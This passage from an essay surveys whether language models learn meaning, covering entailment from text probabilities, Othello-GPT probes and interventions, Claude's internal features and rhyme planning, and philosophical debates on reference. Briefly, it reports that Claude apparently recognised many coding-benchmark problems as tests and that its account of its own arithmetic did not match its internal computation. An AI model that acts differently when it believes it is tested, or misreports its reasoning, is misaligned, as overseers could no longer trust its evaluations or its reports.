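After "John has a cat", the sentence "John has a dog" gets a weight of 4. It doubles the listener's confidence in the truth, which counts as 2³ = 8, and the penalty for saying another sentence halves that. "John has a pet" adds nothing after "John has a cat", so it is half as likely as stopping, whatever the speaker believes. Repeating "John has a pet" is also half as likely as stopping. Both ratios are 0.5, so having a cat entails having a pet. For "John has a dog", the ratio after "John has a cat" averages 0.67 over all speakers, but the ratio for repeating it is 0.5, so there is no entailment. Someone who knew only how often each text occurs could calculate these ratios without knowing what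 a cat is.

Counting sentences in a real corpus would work only for very short sentences. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly GPT-3's training data, and that ten-word sentences would take ten million times as many. A model would therefore have to estimate the probabilities of texts it had never seen. Merrill and colleagues also prove, without relying on Grice, that if a difference in meaning always changes the probability of some text, then an ideal model's probabilities contain enough information to recover any relation of meaning between sentences. The proof doesn't provide a method for recovering these relations.

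Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the formula on six families of real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, with pairs of sentences that people had labelled. They gave each pair a score:

score = log [p(xy) / p(x$)] − log [p(yy) / p(y$)]

In theory, entailed pairs should score about zero and most other pairs should score higher, as "John has a dog" does in the example, at about 0.3. On the broad test sets, entailed pairs scored higher instead, and the scores distinguished the two groups well above chance. Reversed scores distinguished them better when they came from models that predicted text better. Pairs that depended on "and" or "or" followed the original prediction.

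People probably repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In samples of books, news, reviews and other text, the researchers found that between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them, far more than Gricean speakers would produce. Many were repetitions, and others were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer lists everything wrong with a restaurant's oysters and then adds, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." If people often say one thing to lead up to another that it entails, the entailed sentence can be a likely continuation. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models were instead misjudging the probabilities.

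These experiments show that real models pick up information about entailment from real text. They don't confirm the theorem's explanation of how this happens, and the researchers needed labelled examples to discover whether a higher or lower score indicated entailment. According to an erratum to the 2022 paper, the equation can also hold for some rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other. Even a perfect version of the test would recover only relations between sentences, not what the words refer to. For example, "John has a cat" would still entail "John has a pet" if "cat" meant dog and "dog" meant cat.

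### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that relations of this kind make up most of meaning. They point out that many meaningful words, such as "justice", have no obvious referent, and that people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't seem to come from the stamps we have seen. A country could make its stamps from glass, or keep track of them entirely online, and we would still recognise them as stamps. The concept depends on its relations to others, such as payment, letters and delivery, so when credit cards arrived, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

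Conceptual role theory holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. A standard example is force, mass and acceleration in the equation f = ma. The equation doesn't define any of them separately, and most people can't say what mass ultimately is, but the equation still means something to them.

On this view, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means. It lacks the part about how coconuts look, much as people who had never heard of hydrogen lacked part of the concept of water. Piantadosi and Hill think text can convey conceptual roles because people's concepts shaped the text. Similarly, an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Whether a given model has the right roles depends on how its internal states relate to each other.

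Bender and Koller had anticipated a reply like this, saying that calling relations among forms "meaning" leaves out what language is for, which is conveying intents. Piantadosi and Hill's answer about intent is that a model's words express its internal states and that the model probably plans ahead in some implicit way. But the postage stamp example poses some difficulty for them, because a stamp's role includes paying for it and sticking it on a letter, which are things people do, not only words that go together. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory based on inference needs some interaction with the world, to link seeing a cat with saying "This is a cat" and words with what people do next.

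Piantadosi and Hill could accept most of this. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others. Their examples show that reference can't be the whole of meaning, but not that a system could lack reference entirely and still mean what we mean by "coconut".

### Five positions, and a sixth

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate by whether models have reference and whether they have inferential meaning, which lies in the relations between expressions:

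| Position | Inferential meaning? | Reference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches the structure of the world |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because the model is linked to the people whose words it learned |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, because they learn from human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and links to people |

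He assigns Searle and Bender and Koller to position 1, Piantadosi and Hill to position 2, and Mollo and Millière to position 5. He doubts that anyone really holds position 1. A model without inferential meaning would have to memorise every inference it makes, but models are too small to memorise most of their training data. Bender and Koller do say that models learn "some reflection of meaning", so their disagreement with position 2 may be largely about what counts as meaning.

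Søgaard objects to position 5 by imagining a model that already converses so well that human feedback changes none of its parameters. Position 5 implies that the model's words would refer to things after the feedback but not before, even though the model is identical, which Søgaard considers absurd. But a real banknote is money and a perfect forgery is not, even though the two can also be identical. Whether reference works the same way depends on how words come to refer in a community of speakers, and how to judge position 4 depends on this too.

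### Matching two languages without a dictionary

Søgaard's case for position 3 over position 2 relies on a result in machine translation. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, with related words close together. Researchers can take two such spaces, built separately from text in two languages, and match their words without a dictionary.

Three words are enough to show how this is possible. Suppose that the English space has these distances:

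- dog to wolf: 2
- dog to car: 7
- wolf to car: 8

The German space contains three words that you don't know, which we can call P, Q and R:

- P to R: 2
- Q to R: 7
- P to Q: 8

The words at distances 2 and 7 from the other two must correspond, so R is "dog". That makes P "wolf" and Q "car". You have translated *Hund*, *Wolf* and *Auto* without seeing any of them next to an English word.

Real spaces have many thousands of words and match only roughly. Early methods used a few dozen known pairs, such as numbers or loan words, to line up the rest. A later method needs no known pairs. One network, the generator, moves the English points into the German space. Another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the moved points from real German ones. Training improves both networks until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two sets of points, and each English word then lies near its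 likely translation. Researchers can use the resulting word list to start training a full translation system.

Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had only inferential meaning, so they must have more. The premise is doubtful, because English and German speakers draw similar inferences about dogs, wolves and cars, and that similarity could be enough to match the words without connecting "dog" or *Hund* to actual dogs. Bender and Koller considered early translation systems of this kind and suggested that, if they became as accurate as ordinary ones, this might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

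The argument is stronger when one of the two spaces doesn't come from language. Søgaard cites experiments that aligned a text model's space with that of a model trained on images, using very few labelled examples. This comes close to Bender and Koller's test with the unlabelled photographs. A few labels may be enough to link "dog" to pictures of dogs, because the text model has already learned most of the structure. If the octopus could see the islands and knew what a few of the words referred to, it might work out which object was a coconut.

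Søgaard claims only weak reference, a link to some representation of the world, such as images or brain scans. Strong reference would be a link to the world itself, and philosophers have long doubted that matching structure can provide it. One objection goes back to the mathematician Max Newman, who pointed out in 1928 that structure is too easy to find. If the distances between "dog", "wolf" and "car" in a model's space are 2, 7 and 8, we can assign the same distances to a spoon, a key and the moon, and the two sets then match perfectly. Søgaard replies that we aren't free to invent the relations. The measure of distance in a model's space is fixed, and the relations on the other side have to be ones we recognise, such as distance in time or being a kind of something, which rules out the arbitrary distances in the example.

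It is harder to show that the match is what makes the words refer. The philosopher Nicholas Shea requires that a system use the match and that the match directly explain the system's success. Søgaard thinks models meet this condition because they use distances and directions in their spaces to draw analogies, and because they perform better when their structure is closer to that of other languages or of databases of facts. Frances Egan, another philosopher, objects that what counts as a direct explanation depends partly on what we find simple, which seems a poor basis for deciding what a word refers to. A model trained only to predict text could instead succeed because its structure matches the way people write about dogs, whether or not it matches dogs themselves.

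The same pattern can also match more than one thing. A street plan of Leeds might happen to fit a town in Australia, but it would still be a map of Leeds, because someone drew it there and people use it to get around the city. If words are like maps in this respect, even a perfect match would not settle what a model's words refer to, and we would have to ask where the model got them and how people use them.

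## What models represent inside and how they plan text

Researchers who look inside language models ask what information a network's activity contains, and whether the network uses that information to produce its output. "Activity" here means the lists of numbers that the layers compute for a particular text, not the network's parameters. The second question matters because these numbers could match dogs, wolves and cars very closely without affecting anything the model writes.

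### Probing and intervention

Researchers use probes to find out what information the activity contains. Suppose they want to know whether a model's activity differs for true and false statements. They run the model on many of both, record the activity at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict "true" or "false" from the recorded numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

P(label | x) = softmax(Wx + b)

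where x is the activity, the probe learns W and b, and softmax turns scores into probabilities, as it does when a model scores the next token. If the probe also classifies new statements correctly, the activity must contain the information in some form.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe of this kind that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using the 12th layer of Llama-3-8B. They conclude that a model can determine whether a statement is true and still produce a wrong answer. The probe alone can't establish this, because it learned from labels that researchers provided and may have found a pattern that the model's later layers ignore.

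An intervention tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Researchers change the network's internal activity and check whether its output changes as they predicted. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells a thought experiment in which a bird seems to follow your board game and calls out legal moves. You then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. Like a probe's result, this doesn't show that the bird uses the grid. If you replace a seed with one of the other kind and the bird's next calls fit the changed grid, you have much better evidence that the bird uses it.

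Interventions can mislead too, because a large enough change to a network will disrupt almost anything it does. The evidence is strongest when a specific change produces a specific result and random changes of the same size do not.

### A board that the network never saw

The thought experiment is based on a real network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. For example, if A1 is empty, A2 and A3 hold white discs and A4 holds a black one, Black can play A1 and turn the two white discs black. The network received only the names of the squares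 played, in order, without the board, the colours or the rules.

After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

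They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. A more complex probe, a small network, got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had done poorly because the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. The same black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time.

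For the interventions, Li and colleagues altered the activity until their probe reported a different colour on one square. In the example above, changing A2 from white to black should make A1 illegal, unless a move there traps discs along another line. If the altered board had eight legal moves, they took the network's eight top predictions and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a list of numbers to the activity, such as the one for "mine":

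| Change to the represented board | Average errors without the intervention | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| One disc changes colour, giving a position that can occur in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One disc changes colour, giving a position that cannot occur in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changes colour (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc disappears (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

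The second row is the most informative because no game in the training data could have reached those positions, yet the network's predictions followed the rules for them almost perfectly.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven recovered the layout of the board and learned very similar board features. The result therefore doesn't depend on one small network.

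### Rules of thumb and impossible streets

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the right board. They had expected the network to compute the board first and then find the legal moves. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough. The network's representation of the board still had some influence, because changing it late in the game altered the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors.

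Another group studied individual neurons and stated their conclusion in their title, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and discs are already on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies only to that part of the board and is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the error. The network seems to combine a great many such rules.

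A person would update the board after every move, but a transformer can't easily do this. The board it computes after one move ends up in a late layer, where the early layers can't use it for the next move. Updating the board one move at a time could take up to 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight. One commenter on the heuristics study therefore suggested that a collection of local rules may be close to the best such a network can do. These rules can be very accurate, but they give less reason to expect success in situations they don't cover.

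*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reconstructs the street map implied by the directions of a network trained on routes through Manhattan. The reconstruction added streets to the real ones only when a route required it, yet the resulting map included streets running in physically impossible directions. The researchers also reconstructed a map from correct routes into which they had inserted errors at the same rate as the network made them. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network hadn't simply made a few slips while following a correct map. A network like this may give good directions for ordinary journeys, but there is little reason to trust it when a closed road forces a detour.

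### Shared features and intermediate steps

Large language models are harder to study than Othello-GPT, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, by training a substitute for parts of it. The substitute has 30 million units, called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or the end of a line of verse. The researchers traced which features influenced which others, then tested the results by intervening in the original model.

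The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model therefore worked out the state as an intermediate step, though it also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

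Some features work across languages. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions. They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, which they had found using an English prompt. The model produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. To get this result, the researchers had to set the synonym features unnaturally high, at about six times their usual activity, although the effect began at about four times.

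To see how common such sharing is, they compared the model's activity on paragraphs and their translations:

overlap = number of features active in both / number active in either

The overlap in features between languages was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which share very few tokens. English still had a privileged role, because the shared features had stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages.

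To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total on one path and worked out the last digit on another, then combined the results to get 95. A feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 helped with the last digit. This feature was surprisingly general, since it was also active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

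These results come from selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model produces one token at a time, but predicting the next token can require looking ahead. In a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the Anthropic researchers gives the example of asking what you call someone who studies the stars. To answer "An astronomer", the model has to choose "An" rather than "A", and that choice depends on the word that follows.

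Rhyme requires looking further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made "habit" more likely and changed the words leading up to it. The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

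Three studies from 2026 tested how common planning is in models that anyone can download. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes the later word (forward planning) and also causes the model to prepare for it with suitable earlier words (backward planning). Predicting the output far in advance with a probe isn't enough, since a probe could do the same for a program that doesn't plan, such as one that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

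The largest model studied in detail, Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters, met this standard on short phrases. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it had active features for "accountant", which led it to write "an". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. When models wrongly chose "a", making the features five times as active often corrected the mistake, while strengthening random features did not.

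When writing couplets, the same family of models mostly seemed to select the rhyme near the end of the second line, using information from the first. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the intended new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the words before the rhyme did little to lead up to it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme with "wing" into a rhyme with "light", they compared the average activity at the end of many lines with each rhyme and added 1.5 times the difference:

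change = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

One model had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. It chose the right rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line contained clues to the rhyme. They call this kind of planning universal, though weaker in small models.

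In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where models of up to 70 billion parameters hold the rhyme. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a line that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the model switched to the other rhyme in 63% of samples, although this figure comes from only five pairs of lines. Replacing the output of just five of the network's components recovered about 90% of this effect. In all the other models, the replacement at the line break had almost no effect. These models relied throughout on the last word of the first line, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, which shows that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use at that position.

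| Study | Models | Does changing activity before the second line change the rhyme? | Do the earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, in 70% of cases | Yes, in the examples examined |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | About 40% of the time in larger models | Very little |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32 billion parameters | Yes, in nearly all models about as often as they normally rhyme | Yes, more than chance |
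| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion parameters | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |

These results conflict less than they appear to. Changing the activity at the last word of the first line may only alter which sound the model retrieves later, so a new rhyme doesn't by itself show that the model chose a word in advance. Maar and colleagues found better evidence in the words leading up to the rhyme. Their test removes the first line, so it can detect even slight preparation. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, which may have pulled the model towards the original rhyme and hidden a slight effect. Together, the studies suggest that many models prepare somewhat for a rhyme, but that far fewer firmly choose it at the line break.

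Training may also affect how much a model plans. During pre-training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so even if it wrongly predicts "a", it still gets "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on the model's own output rewards planning more, because the model has to continue from its mistakes. Maar and colleagues did find stronger planning in models with post-training. Preparing for a rhyme may still have nothing to do with agency, since the model may have no purpose in writing the poem.

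### Parrot, pathfinder or partial model

Birhane and McGann describe a language model as a statistical model of the relations between tokens, together with a pathfinding mechanism that continues the input along a valid sequence. None of the experiments contradict this. Othello-GPT, for example, learned relations between moves and used them to continue games. But the description doesn't specify what kind of statistical model a network learns. The legal moves in Othello depend on the colours of the discs, which are not given in the training data, and Othello-GPT predicted moves partly by computing those colours. A statistical model of tokens can therefore include a model of the process that produced them.

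"Stochastic parrot" is a stronger description. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for a system that haphazardly stitches together pieces of language from its training data, using probabilities but without reference to meaning. Stitching doesn't explain how Othello-GPT handled impossible boards, or how features from an English prompt produced the right synonym in Chinese. "Haphazard" is also a poor description of a line that leads up to its rhyme. The label fits the evidence of patchwork much better if it means that models stitch together learned rules instead of pieces of text. Even then, a system that combines local rules to represent a new position is doing more than parroting its training data.

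The claim that models produce text "without reference to meaning" is harder to test. If meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, as Bender and Koller define it, a model's internal representation of a board or a state capital doesn't count as meaning, however well the model uses it. The internal evidence counts against the claim that models stitch text together, but it doesn't settle the dispute about meaning.

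Large language models are best described as having a partial model of what the text is about. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden internal model of the game. Whether that amounts to understanding depends partly on the definition. Keller and Eisenmann report that some accounts of understanding require only successful performance, while others also require a suitable internal model. The Manhattan network could satisfy the first kind of account on ordinary routes but fail the second. Keller and Eisenmann reject the idea that a system must have a cognitive ability either at a human level or not at all. If they are right, the network's impossible streets don't prove that it understands nothing about the city, since a network can represent some streets correctly and others badly.

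The Dallas example is partial evidence that a large language model can understand in the inferential sense. It shows a model making a correct inference through an intermediate step, but it doesn't show that the model handles every inference this way or has one consistent picture of the world.

### Who supplies the meaning?

A sceptic may object that researchers are reading the board or the state of Texas into the numbers, because they choose what to look for, provide the labels for the probes and name the features. Newer methods use a model to do some of this work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to turn a model's activity into explanations in ordinary language. According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the explanations showed signs that Claude was treating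 the problem as a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark. The post also warns that the explanations can contain false claims and vary with the layer, so researchers need to check them in other ways.

Asking the model itself isn't a reliable alternative. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It didn't mention the rough estimate they had found inside it. Some internal activity may be easier for a model to report. A summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes a July 2026 finding by Anthropic that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing.

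Interventions provide a better reply to the sceptic. When researchers change the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions change to fit the rules of Othello, whatever name researchers give that representation. The network's categories can also differ from the ones researchers expect, as when it used "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". So the structure is in the network, and the network uses it.

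But this doesn't fully determine what the structure represents. Suppose someone replaced the name of every square with the name of a town, so that A1 became Aberdeen and A2 became Bath. The network receives each name only as a number, so it could learn exactly the same structure from the new lists. We would say it represented an Othello board, not the towns, because we know the lists came from games of Othello. This may not matter much for a game, because anything that follows all the rules of Othello is a game of Othello. It matters more for Texas, because another place could stand in all the same relations in a model and still not be Texas.

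## Whether the words a model produces refer to anything

Suppose a model writes, "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic." Most logicians would call this false, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any workable system of axioms for arithmetic leaves some questions unanswered. Giuseppe Peano was an earlier Italian mathematician, known for his own set of axioms.

But the sentence makes a false claim about Peano only if "Peano" refers to Peano. If the name referred to whoever proved the theorem, the sentence would be about Gödel and would be true. If the name refers to nobody, the sentence makes no claim, just as cracks in a wall that happened to form the same letters would make no claim.

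Whether the words in a model's sentence refer to anything is a separate question from what the model has learned. A model might have a rich internal representation of Peano's life even though its words refer to nobody, or it might have learned almost nothing about him and still produce a word that refers to him.

### A name's history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. At a picnic, you notice that ants have traced the sentence about Peano in the sand. At the same moment, your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants have not said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like the ants' trail or Luke's message.

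Luke's word refers to Peano even if what Luke believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. Suppose that all Luke has ever read about Peano is one sentence, which wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. Philosophers long held that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. On that view, Luke's message would be about Gödel, and true, because Luke's only real belief about Peano fits Gödel. But the message is false, so something other than his beliefs must connect the name to Peano.

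Externalists, following Saul Kripke and Putnam, look for that connection outside the speaker's head. In Kripke's picture, people give someone a name, which then passes from speaker to speaker. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because such a chain leads from Peano through the article to Luke.

Putnam imagined a Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that its rivers contain a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had used it for. Putnam also thought speakers defer to experts. If you can't tell elms from beeches and call an elm a beech, you have said something false, because your word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

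Suppose a model trains on the article Luke read and then produces the same sentence. Its input was more than a string of letters, because people had been using the name to refer to Peano for over a century. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that such a history can give a word its reference even if the producer has no access to it. Luke's word, for example, refers to Peano even though Luke hasn't learned much about him. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who asked whether a model could *learn* what words refer to.

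In this account, whether a model's "Peano" refers to Peano depends on whether the model belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether models belong, but they offer an example. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages from his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would accept him as a member of our community and take his "Peano" to refer to Peano. The example suggests that a language user needs no contact with the world beyond text. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out, so the example doesn't show that something without wishes could belong to the community.

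### Whether history is enough

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that besides a causal chain, Kripke required each person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be minimal, since small children use names successfully without being able to explain what reference is. They leave open whether a model could have this intention.

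Ostertag mainly argues against "naïve externalism", the view that a word's history determines its reference without any help from intentions. That history can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because there was no XYZ on Earth. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was present wherever people used the word for H₂O. Appealing to experts doesn't help much, because chemists call impure samples "water" when they want a drink, and even in the laboratory what they count as water depends on the experiment.

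The same problem arises for names. When Peano's parents named him, his nose was also present, so something must have made "Peano" refer to the boy rather than his nose. The obvious candidate is what his parents had in mind.

This is a good argument that contact alone can't give a word its first reference. It is less damaging to the claim that models' words refer, because models join the chain much later. The history they inherit includes the intentions of earlier speakers, so Luke doesn't have to decide again that "Peano" refers to a man and not a nose. Much therefore depends on whether each new user needs an intention. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if deferring to other speakers isn't essential to reference, but has doubts about both.

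### Meaning inside the speaker

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject externalism as a general theory. They are internalists, who locate meaning in the mind. They hold that people refer to things by using words, and that the words themselves don't refer. People can do this because they have intentions and an internal model of the world. Luke's message is false relative to that internal model. A reader sees the same marks in his message and in the ants' trail, but suspects that only Luke meant something by them.

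They also point out that externalists mostly discuss names and natural kinds such as water. The history of "democracy" doesn't lead back to an object that somebody named. "Here" usually refers to where the speaker is, and it is unclear where a model is. So even if externalism works for "Peano", it may show only that some of a model's words refer.

Another of their examples seems to support externalism. They imagine a model that is as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia but was trained only on ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences. They think its output would obviously have no philosophical significance. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree, and explain that this is because the trails have no history of use. The words in Wikipedia do have one, and anyone who thinks that makes a difference has a reason to be an externalist.

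Baggio and Murphy nevertheless worry about saying that nothing in a model's output refers to anything. If nothing did, the mistakes in a model's biography of Peano would be mistakes about him only under some reader's interpretation. They suggest that the character a model plays, as distinct from the model itself, might count as a member of a linguistic community. We could then take "electron" in a machine-written summary to refer to electrons.

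### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept the conclusion that worries Baggio and Murphy. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if their producer has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models cannot have the right kind of intentions.
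3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

If they are right, the model's sentence about Peano isn't false. It isn't about anyone.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases of ambiguity. In one, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying kind of bat, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally take her to mean that kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that her statement was still false, because she meant the animal.

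They then extend the point to all words. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which she is speaking. The intention can be implicit. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal that corresponds to her word, and that a thought containing this concept explains why she spoke.

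To support the second premise, they argue that tokens often don't match units of meaning, and that "bat" has the same vector, or list of numbers, in both senses. They also argue that models learn only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs the models had would be about tokens. They add that the software picks each token partly at random, whereas Sita chooses among ways of expressing the same thought.

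These reasons are weaker than they look. Later layers adjust the vector for "bat" to its context, models can be trained on ratings or checked results as well as on predicting existing text, and an operator can turn the randomness off. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. Researchers have found connections that look rather like this. For example, when they replaced Claude's features for Texas with those for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

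Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that nothing makes those features about Texas. But they would need to explain what makes Sita's concept about bats. They could point to her history or her causal links to bats, but a model also has a history and causal links, though less direct ones.

### Deference, "and", and learning from outputs

Externalists would answer the first premise by saying that a speaker can defer to the community instead of intending anything in particular. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deferring itself requires an intention. They quote Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The name reached that person through a chain of speakers going back to the emperor, but it now refers to the aardvark because its new user didn't intend to keep the old reference.

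The aardvark example shows that an intention can break the chain, but not that staying on the chain requires one. Perhaps a word keeps its old reference unless somebody changes it, and a model that writes "Peano" in the usual way hasn't changed it.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the related proposal that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the information a chatbot associates with that name came from a famous boxer, the chatbot would be talking about the boxer when it told another Muhammad his credit score. This is a serious problem for a theory that gives each string of letters a single referent, but less serious for one that considers how a model processes the name in context.

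Others appeal to conceptual role, the idea that meaning comes from relations among concepts. The most favourable case for this view is "and". If a model infers "Peano was Italian" from "Peano was Italian and Gödel was Austrian", and follows the other rules for "and", it might seem to mean what we mean by the word. But an electronic AND gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are on, has the same pattern without joining statements. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the pattern amounts to "and" only if what it joins can be true or false. That seems right, but they then rely on their earlier claim that a model's sentences can't be true or false, which their opponents reject.

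They argue that people learn from meaningless text by supplying an "ersatz meaning" themselves. Readers treat the output as if a competent and cooperative speaker had produced it. When a model answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers assume that "bats" means the animal, because the answer would otherwise be false and useless.

This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the result is so often true. We would be astonished if ants kept tracing true sentences about mammals, but it is not surprising that a model produces them, because it learned from people who were writing about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this and still deny that the output has a meaning of its own, but the comparison with ants is then less helpful.

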